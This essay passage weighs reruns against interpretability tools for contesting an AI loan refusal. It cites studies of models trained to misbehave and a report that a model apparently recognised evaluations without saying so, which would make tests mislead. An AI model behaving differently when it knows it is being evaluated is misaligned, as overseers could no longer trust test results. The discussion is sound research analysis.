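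If such a description showed that the loan model had represented the applicant as a non-native speaker, she would have reason to be suspicious but not yet grounds for an appeal, since a model can represent a fact without using it. To test whether the model used this one, someone could rewrite her letter in native-sounding English, keep every fact the same and run the model again.

### Rerunning the model instead

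Karvonen and colleagues show that rerunning a model can reveal a cause of its errors without access to its internals. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, misdescribed what a short piece of code did. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min", although they weren't a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

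The applicant's adviser could do the same with the loan file, running each version 30 times because a language model doesn't always give the same answer.

| Version of the file (invented figures) | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Original, with a debt of 10 and the bank's letter | 27 |
| Letter removed | 26 |
| Debt changed to 0, letter kept | 4 |

Removing the letter makes almost no difference, so the model gave it little or no weight. The letter proves that the debt is 0, and correcting the debt reverses most of the refusals. Together, the letter and this result are the evidence of a wrong figure that a lender should accept by its own standards. The applicant can understand this evidence, and a reviewer can repeat the test.

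Such experiments are also cheap. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' automated system, with 5 to 15 of them, cost roughly $1 to $2. But the applicant would need access to the model, or the lender would have to be required to run the tests for her. The table already uses 90 runs, so a limit like the 50 queries in Stewart's proposal would have to apply to versions of the file, not individual runs.

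The same researchers tested whether reading a model's internal states could replace the experiment. They gave AI agents a record of a model's behaviour and asked them to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter it. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the internal states, including natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. Where the change did affect the behaviour, they explicitly described a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

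Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they tested whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that a model's internal states may contain little information about what it would have done in other circumstances. If so, better descriptions of those states won't answer questions like "would I have got the loan if the debt had been 0?"

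Reruns can show that the letter made no difference without showing why, which matters to a lender that wants to fix the fault. They would also mislead if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Examining the model's internals might help detect this. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, descriptions of the model's internal states suggested that it sometimes recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. Changing how realistic the tests were altered these descriptions as expected. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the model might have been responding to something else about the tests, such as artificial wording.

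### How far better tools could go

The best argument for optimism is that an account of internals could help someone decide which reruns to try. A loan file in a table has a limited number of entries to change, but a file full of letters and statements can be changed in endless ways, and the account could point to the sentence worth changing. In one benchmark that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's internal states did better than agents that couldn't, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

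The tools are also improving quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a method that reads a model's intermediate concepts out as words more reliably than earlier versions did. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, researchers could study a model's parts directly and test their explanations on them, without relying on a second model to put its states into words.

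Such tests can produce faithful accounts. Šekrst and Geld describe one in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation had predicted this result, and a different answer would have counted against it. However, explaining the answer to this one short question took a lot of work.

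The success with deliberately corrupted models may well not carry over to loan refusals. Karvonen and colleagues note that the training that corrupts a model tends to leave traces that stand out because nothing in the prompt accounts for them. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by some detail of the prompt, such as a misread letter, which doesn't stand out in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested why a model behaved oddly, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. An adviser might therefore get equally good ideas about the cause of a refusal by describing it to a chatbot.

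Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Both teams now concentrate on practical safety problems, which don't include helping people appeal against loan refusals.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that explanations need other evidence to overturn a decision. They didn't analyse mechanistic interpretability, but they expect that it wouldn't change this conclusion. Even a flawless account of how the model handled the debt would be no use without the bank's letter. An explanation that proves discrimination is again the exception.

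### Who should read the account

A lender could give the account to the applicant directly, or let an expert read it and pass on what matters. With direct access, she doesn't have to depend on an expert, and she is the most likely to notice a false statement about her own life. But the account's descriptions are fluent, and fluent explanations can persuade people to accept wrong answers. The philosophy students who tried the logit lens struggled to draw general conclusions even with a tutorial.

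An expert could instead investigate with any useful tools and give the applicant a single finding that others can check: "With your debt corrected to 0, the system approves your application in 26 of 30 runs." The applicant doesn't need to know how the expert came to suspect the debt, and an unreliable description of the model's internal workings does little harm if it only suggested what to test. Many people in the holiday-rental study wanted this kind of independent help.

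Experts can be misled too. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that these tools reveal a model's true thoughts will treat a description as testimony, or the lack of an incriminating description as proof of innocence. News reports have encouraged this belief, and Anthropic announced its method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". The company's researchers are more careful. They look for themes that recur across many descriptions and confirm them by other methods before fully trusting them.

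The expert's employer matters as well. A lender's own analyst could run a hundred tests and report only the ones that support the refusal. An adviser working for the applicant has no such motive, but few people would pay one to dispute a small loan. A regulator could spread the cost by examining a system once on behalf of everyone the system assesses. European law already provides a way to get access to such systems, even when a company claims trade secrecy.

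A regulator's general inspection would probably miss the applicant's letter, though, because the system might handle most letters correctly. Only she knows that she paid off the debt, so she has to see the figures in her file and raise the mistake before an expert can test whether it changed the decision.
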